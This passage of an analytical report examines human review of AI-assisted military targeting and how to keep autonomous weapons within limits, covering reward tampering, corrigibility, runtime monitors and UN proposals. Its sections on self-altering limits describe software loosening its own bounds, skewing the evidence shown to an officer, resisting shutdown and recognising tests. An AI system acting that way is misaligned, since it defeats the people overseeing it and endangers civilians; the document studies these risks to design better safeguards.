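Staff cuts may also have removed a source of independent judgment. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, reports that Kelly told Central Command's leader he understood its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. A specialist might also have missed the mistake, but checking for schools was much closer to a specialist's job than to that of someone trying to complete a target list.

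Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, but it has added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes similar software that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

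An automatic comparison with a separate map would take seconds and could well have caught this error. It could also make reviewers less careful, because they may treat the lack of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly did this before the strike, even though Maven could not yet make this comparison. Commanders should measure how many errors people and software catch together, not just how many the new function finds.

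### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The hearing did little to clarify what had happened at Minab. The five witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the records that could settle it.

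Human Rights Watch, one of the organisations that testified, wants to go much further than better review. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. This would remove the risk that people defer to bad recommendations, but it would also rule out software that might find a school in an old target list. A narrower rule could let AI flag problems with a target but not propose one. Reviewers might still be too reassured when the software flagged nothing, but a person would have had to make the case for the strike.

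### Reviews of AI-generated targets in Gaza

The hearing record also included *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine into Israel's targeting in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers said the Lavender system scored people on how likely they were to be militants and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that around 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

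Israel's military acknowledges that the Lavender database exists, but says it is a tool for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The claims about short reviews and the error rate rest on anonymous testimony that the military disputes. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes them harder to dismiss, but these accounts cannot establish how long a typical review took across the whole army.

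If the account is accurate, speed is not the only problem. The depot's officer also takes 20 seconds per target, but that is enough time to check an object's course, speed and identification signal, which are the facts that matter. Nobody can work out in 20 seconds whether a man's phone records and contacts make him a fighter. Checking the target's sex would catch the error only when the software had marked a woman, so it would never catch a male teacher mistaken for a militant.

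Longer reviews might not solve this either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research organisation, argues in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that people who double-check AI cannot be expected to catch every mistake. Mistakes are harder to catch when a conclusion draws on thousands of pieces of data, which no reviewer has time to read.

### What would be a fair comparison?

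People also attack the wrong targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

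Ramos had training, authority and several apparently independent sources, so his case meets most of the conditions for a good approval. But the sources may have been less independent than they seemed, because once a platoon expects an enemy in a certain place, everyone who sees movement there is likely to interpret it the same way. Ramos thinks that AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, because he thinks they cannot infer intent or judge context as soldiers do.

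A single case such as Minab cannot show whether people or machines are more accurate. A fair test would give the same targets, information and time to people alone, software alone, and people assisted by software. It would count missed enemies as well as wrongful attacks, because a reviewer who refused every target would approve no wrongful attacks but miss every enemy. The test should also include the bad weather, camouflage and old records that real reviewers face.

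Published figures fall well short of this. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. But the data first appeared in 2024, so they describe much older software. They also measure object recognition, and an analyst can correctly recognise a building without knowing that it has become a school.

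A person and a machine will not necessarily do better together than alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As software improves, a human reviewer could therefore lower its average accuracy. The reviewer may still be worth having to catch rare but terrible errors, which barely affect an average.

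The number of strikes also matters. Suppose people working without software choose 100 targets a day and get 10 per cent wrong. With software, they choose 1,000 and get 4 per cent wrong. Each strike is less likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistakes rises from ten a day to 40. Supporters might answer that faster strikes save lives overall by shortening a war. Steven Feldstein, one of the September witnesses, doubts that speed can be relied on to do this. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the Iran war had not proved them right.

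### How many wrong targets get through

Commanders can estimate what a review achieves from two numbers: the share of nominations (proposed targets) that are wrong, and the share of those that reviewers catch. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then:

10% × (1 − 0.30) = 7%

Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of those and the other 70 pass, which is 7 per cent of all nominations.

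| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 if 10% are wrong | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 70 | 35 |
| 65% | 35 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

Halving the errors in the nominations prevents as many mistaken approvals as raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from 30 to 65 per cent. It may also be much easier to do, for example by deleting old records before anyone builds a target list from them. But having fewer errors could also lower the catch rate, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

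Whether a review works also depends on how many correct nominations it rejects. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject 30 per cent of both the wrong and the right ones, they approve 70 wrong targets and 630 right ones. The error rate among approved targets is still 10 per cent, so the review has only reduced the number of strikes, as rejecting nominations at random would.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

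Ordinary work records are not enough to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because missed errors look the same as correct approvals. Airports solve a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners notice. A targeting unit can plant false nominations and count how many its reviewers reject.

If the unit plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 per cent. If it plants only 20 and they catch six, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about 15 to 52 per cent, which is too wide to tell a weak review from a fair one.

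The result also helps to estimate how many real errors there are. If the same reviewers catch about 30 per cent of errors and have caught 30 real ones among 1,000 nominations, there were probably about 100 in total, of which they missed roughly 70.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a hospital with a red cross on its roof. A better test would copy the Minab case by pairing an official record that lists a building as military with a recent picture, one click away, that shows a playground. Planted errors should also include friendly forces, duplicate targets and correctly identified targets with the wrong coordinates.

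Planting too many errors distorts the measurement. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If a unit plants errors in a fifth of its nominations, reviewers will be more alert than they are on a normal day. Keeping planted errors rare gives a more accurate result, though it takes much longer to collect 100 of them.

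The unit must also make sure that nobody can attack a planted target. At the depot, the safest method is to run drills with simulated tracks while the interceptors are disarmed. The drills should include mass attacks, since an officer who catches nine errors in ten when little is happening may catch very few when 12 drones arrive together. Planting false tracks during a real attack would be reckless, because each one could take 20 seconds of the officer's time.

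### Signs of rubber-stamping

Between drills, a commander can look for signs that reviewers are approving nominations without checking them. None of these signs is proof.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Nearly all the nominations are correct | Compare the approval rate with the catch rate on planted errors |
| Difficult cases take no longer than easy ones | The screen does not show which cases are difficult | Add conflicting evidence to some drill cases and time the reviews |
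| Reviewers approve targets without opening the pictures or reports | They saw the material in an earlier briefing | Ask them to explain a random sample of approvals |
| Two approvers never disagree | Both are usually right | Have them review the same drill cases separately |
| Refusals become rarer as the queue grows | A real attack contains fewer harmless objects | Repeat the drill at different speeds with the same share of errors |

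Very short review times need the same careful interpretation. An officer may need only three seconds to recognise a large attack drone diving at the depot, but a minute may not be enough to assess a slow object that sends no identification signal. It is more worrying if the officer spends three seconds on each.

Commanders should also look at what happens after a refusal. If a senior officer overturns most refusals, or the same target keeps returning to the queue until somebody approves it, reviewers will learn that refusing is pointless. A log of refusals, with the reasons and eventual outcome of each, would show this pattern. It would also show which refusals were right, so the crew could correct the records or software behind the bad nominations before the next attack.

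## Why a system must not be able to change its own limits

After an attack, the depot's crew might find that the battery's minimum speed is too high, or that the line on the map lets too many attackers through. They could change these settings themselves, or engineers could let the software do it, which would be quicker and would work at any hour. The battery would then be a self-altering system, one that can change its own limits, or the code, data or settings that define them, without human approval.

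A system can learn without changing its own limits. For example, its software can get better at steering an interceptor while the limits set by the commander stay the same. But learning can also change a limit without anyone editing the written rule. If an air-defence battery may fire only at objects that its software labels as attack drones, and that software retrains itself, the retraining changes what the battery may fire at.

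### How a limit becomes a price

Suppose a commander sets a limit, L, and the software picks the highest-scoring action that L allows. Call that action's score V(L). However well the software plans, it cannot score higher than V(L), because it can only choose actions that L allows.

Now give the software one more option, which is to replace L with a looser limit, M, at a cost c. The cost might be a penalty that engineers have written into the scoring. Changing the limit raises the score whenever:

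V(M) − V(L) > c

L therefore restrains the software only while breaking it does not pay. It has become a price rather than a bound.

Suppose the software at the depot scores 100 points for each attacker it stops. With the line 2 km out, each attacker has a 4 per cent chance of getting through, so the expected score is 96 points per attacker. Moving the line out to 3.3 km cuts that chance to 0.8 per cent and raises the expected score to 99.2, a gain of 3.2 points. Engineers have set a penalty of 10 points for moving the line. The total gain is 9.6 points against three attackers, which is less than the penalty, but 12.8 points against four, so the software would move the line if it faced four attackers.

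| Penalty for moving the line | Smallest attack in which moving it pays | Smallest attack if the software expects to escape the penalty half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 drones | 2 drones |
| 50 points | 16 drones | 8 drones |
| 100 points | 32 drones | 16 drones |

If the commander drew the line to protect houses 2.5 km away, the line will fail in the largest attacks, when the most wreckage is falling and the duty officer has the least time to notice.

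A penalty of a million points would outweigh the gain from any realistic attack, but only if the software cannot change the penalty. If it can, it only has to edit a number to avoid it. Engineers would therefore have to put the penalty out of the software's reach, and they could put the limit itself out of reach instead.

The argument applies only to software that compares options by their scores and can find the option of changing L. It does not apply to the Aegis combat system, for example, which matches radar tracks against its crew's rules and does not search for better ones. Some limits should also allow a system to exceed them when the benefit is large enough. A commander who wants to save interceptors may be glad if the battery uses more of them in a large attack. A limit that protects a town should not allow this, because the commander does not want the battery to trade the town for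 a better score.

### Untested settings, errors and intruders

A system that can change its own limits is dangerous even when its scoring does not reward looser limits, partly because tests under one limit do not show how the system will behave under another.

Suppose the battery may fire only at objects flying at 40 to 70 metres per second, and testers find that under this limit it mistakes one harmless object in 200 for a target. The software then lowers the minimum speed to 25 metres per second. Two of the four harmless objects that enter the area each hour are slow aircraft, which the old limit excluded. If the software mistakes one in 20 of these for an attacker, they alone will cause 0.1 unintended engagements an hour, five times the rate the commander accepted. The original tests could not have revealed this, because the old limit prevented the battery from firing at slow aircraft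 however badly the software judged them.

A shutdown test in one setting can be evidence of how a system will behave in another if the two are known to be similar in the ways that matter. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) looks for conditions under which an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a new one. This could eventually reduce the amount of retesting. However, its definition allows an agent to resist shutdown temporarily as long as it shuts down later. That is too weak for a weapon, because an interceptor that resisted shutdown would still stop when it hit something.

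The other reason is that if software can change its own limits, its faults can change them too. A misplaced decimal point could turn a 2 km boundary into a 20 km one. Learning can also loosen limits gradually. Suppose the software lowers its minimum target speed by one metre per second each time a slow attacker gets through. After 15 attacks, the minimum has fallen from 40 to 25 metres per second, which is low enough to include light aircraft, although no single change looked alarming and nobody decided to include them.

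Letting a system change its own limits also helps an intruder. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking into the targeting software, and the same chance of breaking into a separate component that holds the limits. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If the targeting software can edit the limits, breaking into it is enough, and the chance is at least one in 100. Assuming full independence is optimistic, since one stolen maintenance laptop might give access to both, but even partial separation makes the intruder's task harder.

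### Reward tampering, corrigibility and the shutdown problem

AI researchers have studied a problem closely related to the price argument, which they call reward tampering. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which its designers hope represents what they want. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when such a system would have an incentive to interfere with the reward process. It distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it.

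The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also describes feedback tampering, in which a system influences the people whose judgments train its reward function. It illustrates tampering in general with a small simulated world. The designers intend one reward function, but the program calculates rewards from parameters that the agent can switch between −1 and +1 by standing on certain tiles. The agent can therefore collect more reward by visiting a tile than by doing what its designers intended.

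One remedy is to make the system judge every plan by its current reward function, including any plan to change that function. Rewriting the function then brings no benefit by itself. But this would not protect the line at the depot. The software in that example kept its original reward function, and moved the line because the line was stopping it from intercepting more attackers, which that function rewarded.

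Corrigibility is a broader aim, which requires a system to cooperate when people try to correct it or switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 paper, traces the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015 with demanding conditions. The system should respond to a shutdown button, not deceive people, preserve safety measures and tend to repair them if they break. A later, narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires a system to shut down when somebody presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the button press.

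*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and applies the requirement only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since it might be good for a system to encourage people to stop it before a catastrophe. Specifying the circumstances makes sense for weapons, because an interceptor that cuts its motor over a street may do more harm than one that flies on to a field. But if the interceptor's own software decides whether those circumstances apply, it could ignore any request by deciding that they don't.

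Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) explains that a system trained in the ordinary way, to maximise long-term reward, often has an incentive to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would end the rewards. One proposed solution, utility indifference, gives the system a reward equal to what it would lose by being shut down.

In effect, this approach accepts that the software loses points by stopping and tries to replace exactly that number. Suppose the battery's software calculates that it will earn 300 more points if it keeps fighting and none if it stops. A stop command must then award it 300 points. If the award is only 280, the software gains 20 by avoiding the command, and if it is 320, the software gains 20 by provoking one. The right amount changes with every new radar track. Soares and colleagues also wanted the software to repair a broken stop button, but even an exact award gives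 it no reason to do so.

Corrigibility was still an open problem in January 2024, according to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown or interfered with human oversight in experiments. An armed force can use a weapon safely without solving the general problem, but it should not field a weapon whose safety depends on a solution.

### What France and China told the UN

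In its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (April 2021), the French armed forces ministry's Defence ethics committee described fully autonomous weapons as able to change their own rules of operation, and therefore likely to depart from the framework people had set for their use.

That September, France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) brought the idea to the UN talks. The paper defined fully autonomous weapons as those that can act without human supervision or a chain of command, by choosing their own goals or by rewriting their programming or the terms of their mission "without any human validation". France proposed that governments commit not to develop, acquire or use them, because nobody could have lasting assurance that they would comply with the law of armed conflict. This reasoning is similar to the argument about testing, because a legal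 review, like a test, examines a weapon only as it is at the time.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) puts more weight on learning. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons, including "evolution", which means that a device learns from its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". The other four are a lethal payload, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, and killing regardless of conditions and targets.

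The French test is easier to apply because an inspector can ask whether a person validated a change to the depot's speed range. Under the Chinese test, the inspector would have to find out what people had expected the software to learn, which they may never have written down. China itself encouraged governments to develop more specific criteria for evolution.

Neither proposal would stop most self-altering weapons. China suggested a legal ban only on weapons with all five characteristics, so it would not cover a battery that rewrites its own limits but has a working off switch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that this leaves considerable scope for autonomy. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an article based partly on interviews, also calls the threshold extremely high. Chinese delegates replied that they did not consider the definition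 narrow, because rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight.

The French definition has a similar gap because it covers only weapons that act without human supervision. It would not cover the battery if a duty officer supervised it while its software moved the line. The definition also requires that the weapon can act without any assessment by human commanders. An article in War on the Rocks called narrowness the most important feature of the ethics committee's definition. France (2024) later described the weapons it wanted to prohibit as those that act "without any form of human subordination".

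The UN expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025), comes closer to what the depot needs. It says governments should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during a mission. This applies even to a weapon that people supervise and can switch off.

The word "significantly" still needs a definition. If software moves the line by 50 metres after each attack, no single change might count as significant, but after 20 attacks the line would be a kilometre further out. A better rule would measure the total change since a person last approved the setting. The draft is also not binding, and a treaty is unlikely soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations in November and that the talks would continue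 until 2028.

### Could a system value its limits?

The argument that software can raise its score by moving its own limit assumes that the score leaves out whatever the limit protects. If the score gave enough weight to the houses beyond a geographic limit, for example, moving that limit might never raise the score. More generally, a system that shared its commander's values might keep a good limit even if it could remove it.

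This has some theoretical support. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that makes it shut down on command. The proof depends on three formal conditions, a world that suits one of the agent's penalty terms, and physical safeguards in the agent's construction. So even this favourable case does not rely on the agent's incentives alone.

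Another idea is to have the system learn what people value and treat their commands as evidence of those values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined this approach, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and found that the system may ignore a shutdown command if it cannot represent those values correctly. Suppose the depot's software can represent the value of stopping attackers and saving interceptors, but not the danger to a school bus. It might then treat an officer's order to stop as a mistake, because its model contains no good reason to give it.

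Even if engineers could build a system with the right values, they would need to verify that it had them. Most of the relevant evidence comes from language models, which are very different from the software in a small interceptor. But researchers have examined the values of language models more closely than those of other AI systems, so this research is a reasonable guide to how much anyone can currently verify.

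A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely in the models the report covered. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

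Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

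The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. It does not show that the models have bad values. However, a system that stays within its limits because it lacks the capability to get round them may stop doing so after an upgrade. An army that wanted to rely on the system's values would need to know whether those values, or a lack of capability, kept the system within its limits.

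The difficulty goes beyond one company's report. In March, METR (2026) had already suggested that Anthropic's alignment tests might be weaker than they looked because models can tell when they are being tested. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

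This uncertainty favours external limits, because they do little harm if the system's values turn out to be good. If a system would never send an interceptor over the town, a limit forbidding it changes nothing. The harm arises when the limit is wrong and the system would have been right to break it, as in the case of the robotic ambulance that took a longer detour than its commander had allowed. For a weapon, a person can usually correct a bad limit after one failed interception, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong people.

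### Letting the system tighten its limits but not loosen them

A complete ban on self-adjustment would also have drawbacks. Heavy rain might degrade the battery's radar at night, when the officer is too busy to notice. Software that detects the problem could immediately stop the battery from firing at doubtful objects. The UN draft would require human intervention for any significant change, including one that tightened the limits.

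A more flexible rule would let the system tighten its limits while only people could loosen them. Every action allowed under the new limit must also have been allowed under the old one, so the system cannot raise its best available score by making the change. If an error or an intruder caused such a change, the battery could become too cautious, but the change could not give it permission to send interceptors over the town. Earlier tests also remain more useful, because they were done under a limit that already allowed everything the battery may still do.

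Tightening the limits can still do harm, most obviously by leaving the depot undefended. Suppose the battery responds to jamming by tracking each object for 60 seconds before it fires, rather than 10. An attacker is then only 3 km away when the first interceptor launches. The battery has two chances instead of three to hit it before it comes within 800 metres, so the share of attackers that get through rises from 0.8 to 4 per cent. Both interceptions also happen closer to the public road, where wreckage could hit a car. An enemy who knew about this response could jam the radar first and attack a minute later.

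Some changes that seem to tighten a limit have the opposite effect. A stricter test for friendly identification signals makes the battery treat more friendly aircraft as possible targets. A stricter test for valid radio commands could cause an interceptor to reject the officer's order to abort. The rule must therefore be based on what a change allows the battery to do, not on whether a number went up or down. The system should not be able to adjust the controls that people use to stop it.

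If the software shrinks the permitted area while an interceptor is in flight, the interceptor may be left outside the new boundary and have to abort over houses. It would be safer to apply the smaller area only to later launches, unless the interceptor has somewhere harmless to go.

People's reactions can also undo the benefit. If the officer loosens an overcautious battery's limits a little further each time it refuses to fire, the software could learn that refusing leads to more freedom later. Thornley's condition that a system should not try to get its own shutdown button pressed guards against similar manipulation. At the depot, the crew could reduce the risk by restoring only the limit the commander originally approved and treating anything looser as a new decision.

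Requiring a person to restore the old limit every time could leave the battery stuck in its most cautious state during an attack. The commander could instead approve an outer limit and let the software tighten or loosen its own stricter limit within it. The stricter limit would give no firm assurance, because the software could loosen it whenever doing so raised the score, but the outer limit would still hold. For most purposes this is probably better, provided that testers have tried the battery at the outer limit and not only at the cautious settings it normally uses.

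### When the system supplies the evidence

A limit that nobody can edit may still fail if the system controls the information used to check it. Suppose an interceptor must stay within 2 km of its depot, but the check relies on a position that its own guidance software calculates. If that software underestimates the distance by 300 metres, the interceptor can fly 2.3 km out, into an area the limit was meant to protect, while the check still shows 2 km.

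This corresponds to what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the inputs to the reward function, although here an ordinary fault or training could cause it. If the software earns points for interceptions and the check blocks some of them, small position errors that allow more interceptions will raise its score. Training could then reinforce those errors even if the software has no representation of deceit.

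The depot's cap on engagements has the same weakness. The battery is allowed to launch up to 12 interceptors before the officer confirms what they hit. If the targeting software chooses which pictures the officer sees, it could leave out the unclear ones, and the officer would restart the count because of 12 convincing images. The battery would have stayed within its cap and a person would have approved each restart, but the software would have influenced the officer's decision.

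The information that a limit depends on therefore needs the same protection as the limit itself. The line should use a position from a source that the guidance software cannot alter, and the officer should be able to open any camera feed, not just the selected pictures. Protecting the information is harder when only one radar can detect an object, because a second computer that reads the same faulty track will repeat the mistake. The commander may then do better with a cruder limit that depends on less information. For example, an interceptor with only enough charge to fly 2 km in still air may drift somewhat further in a strong wind, but a software error cannot take it 20 km.

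## Enforcing limits outside the system that acts

An interceptor with only enough charge to fly 2 km needs no software to enforce that distance limit. Most other limits need a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks each action against the limits and can block it. The monitor reads a clock, a counter or a position, and it must run outside the targeting software so that this software cannot change the limits.

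### Three requirements from computer security

Security engineers worked out what such a component needs long before anyone built autonomous drones. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that a user might be hostile and might write programs to reach other people's secrets. It proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and set three requirements for it:

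- the mechanism must always run
- nobody can tamper with it
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely

A monitor that always runs covers every route to a launch. At the depot, these include the automatic mode, the duty officer's manual launch button and the maintenance mode technicians use to test the launcher. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that failed this requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. A launcher whose maintenance mode skips the area check has the same fault. The monitor must also keep checking after launch, because an interceptor that takes off legally can still cross the line on the map.

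Engineers can protect the monitor from tampering by giving it a separate processor, and memory that the targeting software cannot write to. They also need to protect it from repair crews, stolen laptops and anyone who captures an interceptor.

A monitor must be small enough to examine, or nobody can vouch for it. The Honeywell operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A monitor needs very little code to check whether a position is inside a boundary, a time has passed and a count has reached 12. A neural network that recognises drones may have millions of parameters, and nobody can list what it will do with every possible image.

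The panel doubted that security added to a finished system would work. This is a problem for armies that buy cheap drones whose guidance and firing software share one circuit board, because a monitor added later may have no way to interrupt the firing signal. Anderson also noted that the three requirements depend on correct identification of users, secure communications and working hardware. If identification fails, even a perfect monitor at the depot would enforce limits that an impostor had loaded.

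*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an AI system's high-risk actions may go ahead, acknowledges that its rules do not establish that the monitor applying them has these properties. A contract for the depot's battery should therefore specify both the limits and how the monitor must be built.

### How runtime assurance works

Security monitors mostly allow or refuse. An aircraft in flight also needs something safe to do after a refusal. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, which works like this:

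1. An untrusted controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, other complex software or a person.
2. A monitor predicts whether the vehicle would still have a safe way out after following the command.
3. If it would, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it would not, a simple, trusted backup controller takes over and carries out a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
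5. The untrusted controller gets control back when a set condition is met, or not at all.

The version that switches between two controllers is called the Simplex architecture. An early paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed it as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system was running.

The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore keep the vehicle out of every state from which the backup controller could not save it.

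The main advantage is that the monitor gets no harder to check as the untrusted controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to recheck it when the controller changes. But the check covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. If a software update makes the depot's battery misidentify friendly drones as attackers, the monitor will keep the battery's interceptors inside the line but will not stop them from shooting down those drones.

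The backup controller is usually trusted, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) explores a design in which neither controller is trusted. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in this design the backup only proposes escape routes, the monitor checks each one, and the vehicle falls back on the last route that passed.

The standards body ASTM International has published a standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, F3269. It allows several recovery functions to run side by side, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of no-fly zones. This gives manufacturers a possible route to certifying aircraft whose main software they cannot fully verify. The standard covers how an aircraft behaves in flight, so an interceptor could comply with it and still attack the wrong target.

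### Auto GCAS and the X-62A

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots. Auto GCAS predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and takes control when that path is about to meet the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

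Flying into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system and has an interest in its reputation, but the two counts are close, and a pilot unconscious in a dive would almost certainly have crashed without it.

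The designers of Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This made sense because pilots would have switched off a system that kept taking over the controls. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make Auto GCAS wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

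A weapon's monitor needs a different order of priorities, because it mostly protects people who are not on board and never agreed to the risk. Auto GCAS also stops intervening if a supporting system fails, which is sensible when a pilot is flying. An interceptor has no pilot to take over, so it should disarm if its monitor fails.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, has similar protection for flights controlled by AI. Automatic safety trips can disconnect the experimental software, and safety pilots on board can also take over. Machine-learning software first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. It also said in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical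 software over 21 test flights.

The flights are good evidence that engineers can change untrusted software quickly if fixed protections surround it. They are weaker evidence about weapons that fly alone, because trained pilots were aboard, nobody fired a weapon, and the opponent was known in advance. The protections therefore never had to prevent an attack on the wrong target.

### The barrier condition

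Switching to a backup at the last moment can be abrupt. A monitor can instead adjust commands gradually as a vehicle gets closer to a limit. Engineers choose a function h(x), where x is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The vehicle is safe while h(x) ≥ 0, and the monitor allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At the edge, where h is zero, it must not shrink at all.

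Suppose h is an interceptor's distance from the line on the map and α is 0.2 per second. The interceptor may fly towards the line at up to 60 metres per second when it is 300 metres away, 20 when it is 100 metres away and 2 when it is 10 metres away.

A higher α lets the interceptor fly at full speed for longer but requires harder braking. At 60 metres per second, meeting the condition requires a deceleration of up to 60α. If the interceptor can brake at 20 metres per second squared, α cannot exceed one third, and the interceptor must start slowing 180 metres from the line. With α at 0.5, it would start slowing only 120 metres out and would need to brake at 30 metres per second squared, so it could not meet the condition even though the formula would still look correct on paper.

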